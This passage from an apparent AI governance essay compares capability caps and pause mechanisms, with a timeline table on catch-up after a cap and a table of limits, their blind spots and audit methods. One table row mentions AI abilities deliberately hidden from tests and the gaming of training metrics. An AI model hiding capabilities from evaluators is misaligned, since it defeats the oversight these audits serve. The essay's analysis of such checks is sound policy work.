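Larsen and colleagues make a similar argument about loss limits. An overhang makes a limit harmful overall only if faster progress after the limit ends does more damage than the extra time had prevented. There may also be no sudden jump if the limit stays in place or governments lift it gradually.

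Suppose that, without a cap, AI would become dangerous in 12 months and then take 18 months to reach superintelligence. A two-year cap starts now and keeps AI below the dangerous level. The two models from AI Impacts give very different results:

| | Time before AI becomes dangerous | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 12 months | 18 months |
| Cap, then full catch-up by month 30 | 24 months | 6 months |
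| Cap, then progress at the old rate | 36 months | 18 months |

If progress catches up fully, the cap adds a year at the beginning but removes one from the most dangerous period. If later time is more valuable, as Lifland and colleagues think, this is a bad trade unless people use the early year for something that lasts, such as better monitoring or a stronger agreement. If progress resumes at its old rate, the cap adds two years without shortening the later period. The cap could still be worthwhile if the result falls between these extremes, particularly if regulators slow the catch-up.

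### Comparing the limits

Limits on results need good tests, but limits on inputs such as research compute also require judgement, because someone has to decide which work counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026) note in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the most robust rule would count everything an AI company does. They propose a narrower rule so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety research and outside customers. In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, but they treat activities that use little compute as negligible. Ignoring those activities is reasonable for most research, but some important algorithms took very little compute to discover.

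| Limit | What it measures | What it misses | How auditors could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on training compute | FLOP used for one model | Better methods, and more computation when people use a model | Chip registers, inspections and records of training runs |
| Falling cap on training compute | The same, against a lower number each year | Sudden advances between revisions, and gains from existing models | The same, plus regular tests of how much capability a given amount of compute buys |
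| Approved template or whitelist | The design and methods used in training | Better data and tasks, software built around the model, and secret research | Review of training code and data |
| Cap on research compute | Computing power spent on improving AI | More productive experiments, and research labelled as other work | Job logs, random checks and auditors inside the company |
| Waiting period | How long ago a model used for AI research finished training | Research by people and older models | Records of which models do which work |
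| Pretraining loss | How well a base model predicts text | Post-training, tools and longer reasoning | A shared secret text, loss per character and review of training for gaming |
| Capability index | Scores on a set of tests | Untested or deliberately hidden abilities, and later improvements | Private tests of internal models, with further training to reveal hidden abilities |
| Assessed risk | The estimated chance of a catastrophe | Dangers that the assessors overlook, and some long-term effects | Several independent assessors with the same access as employees |
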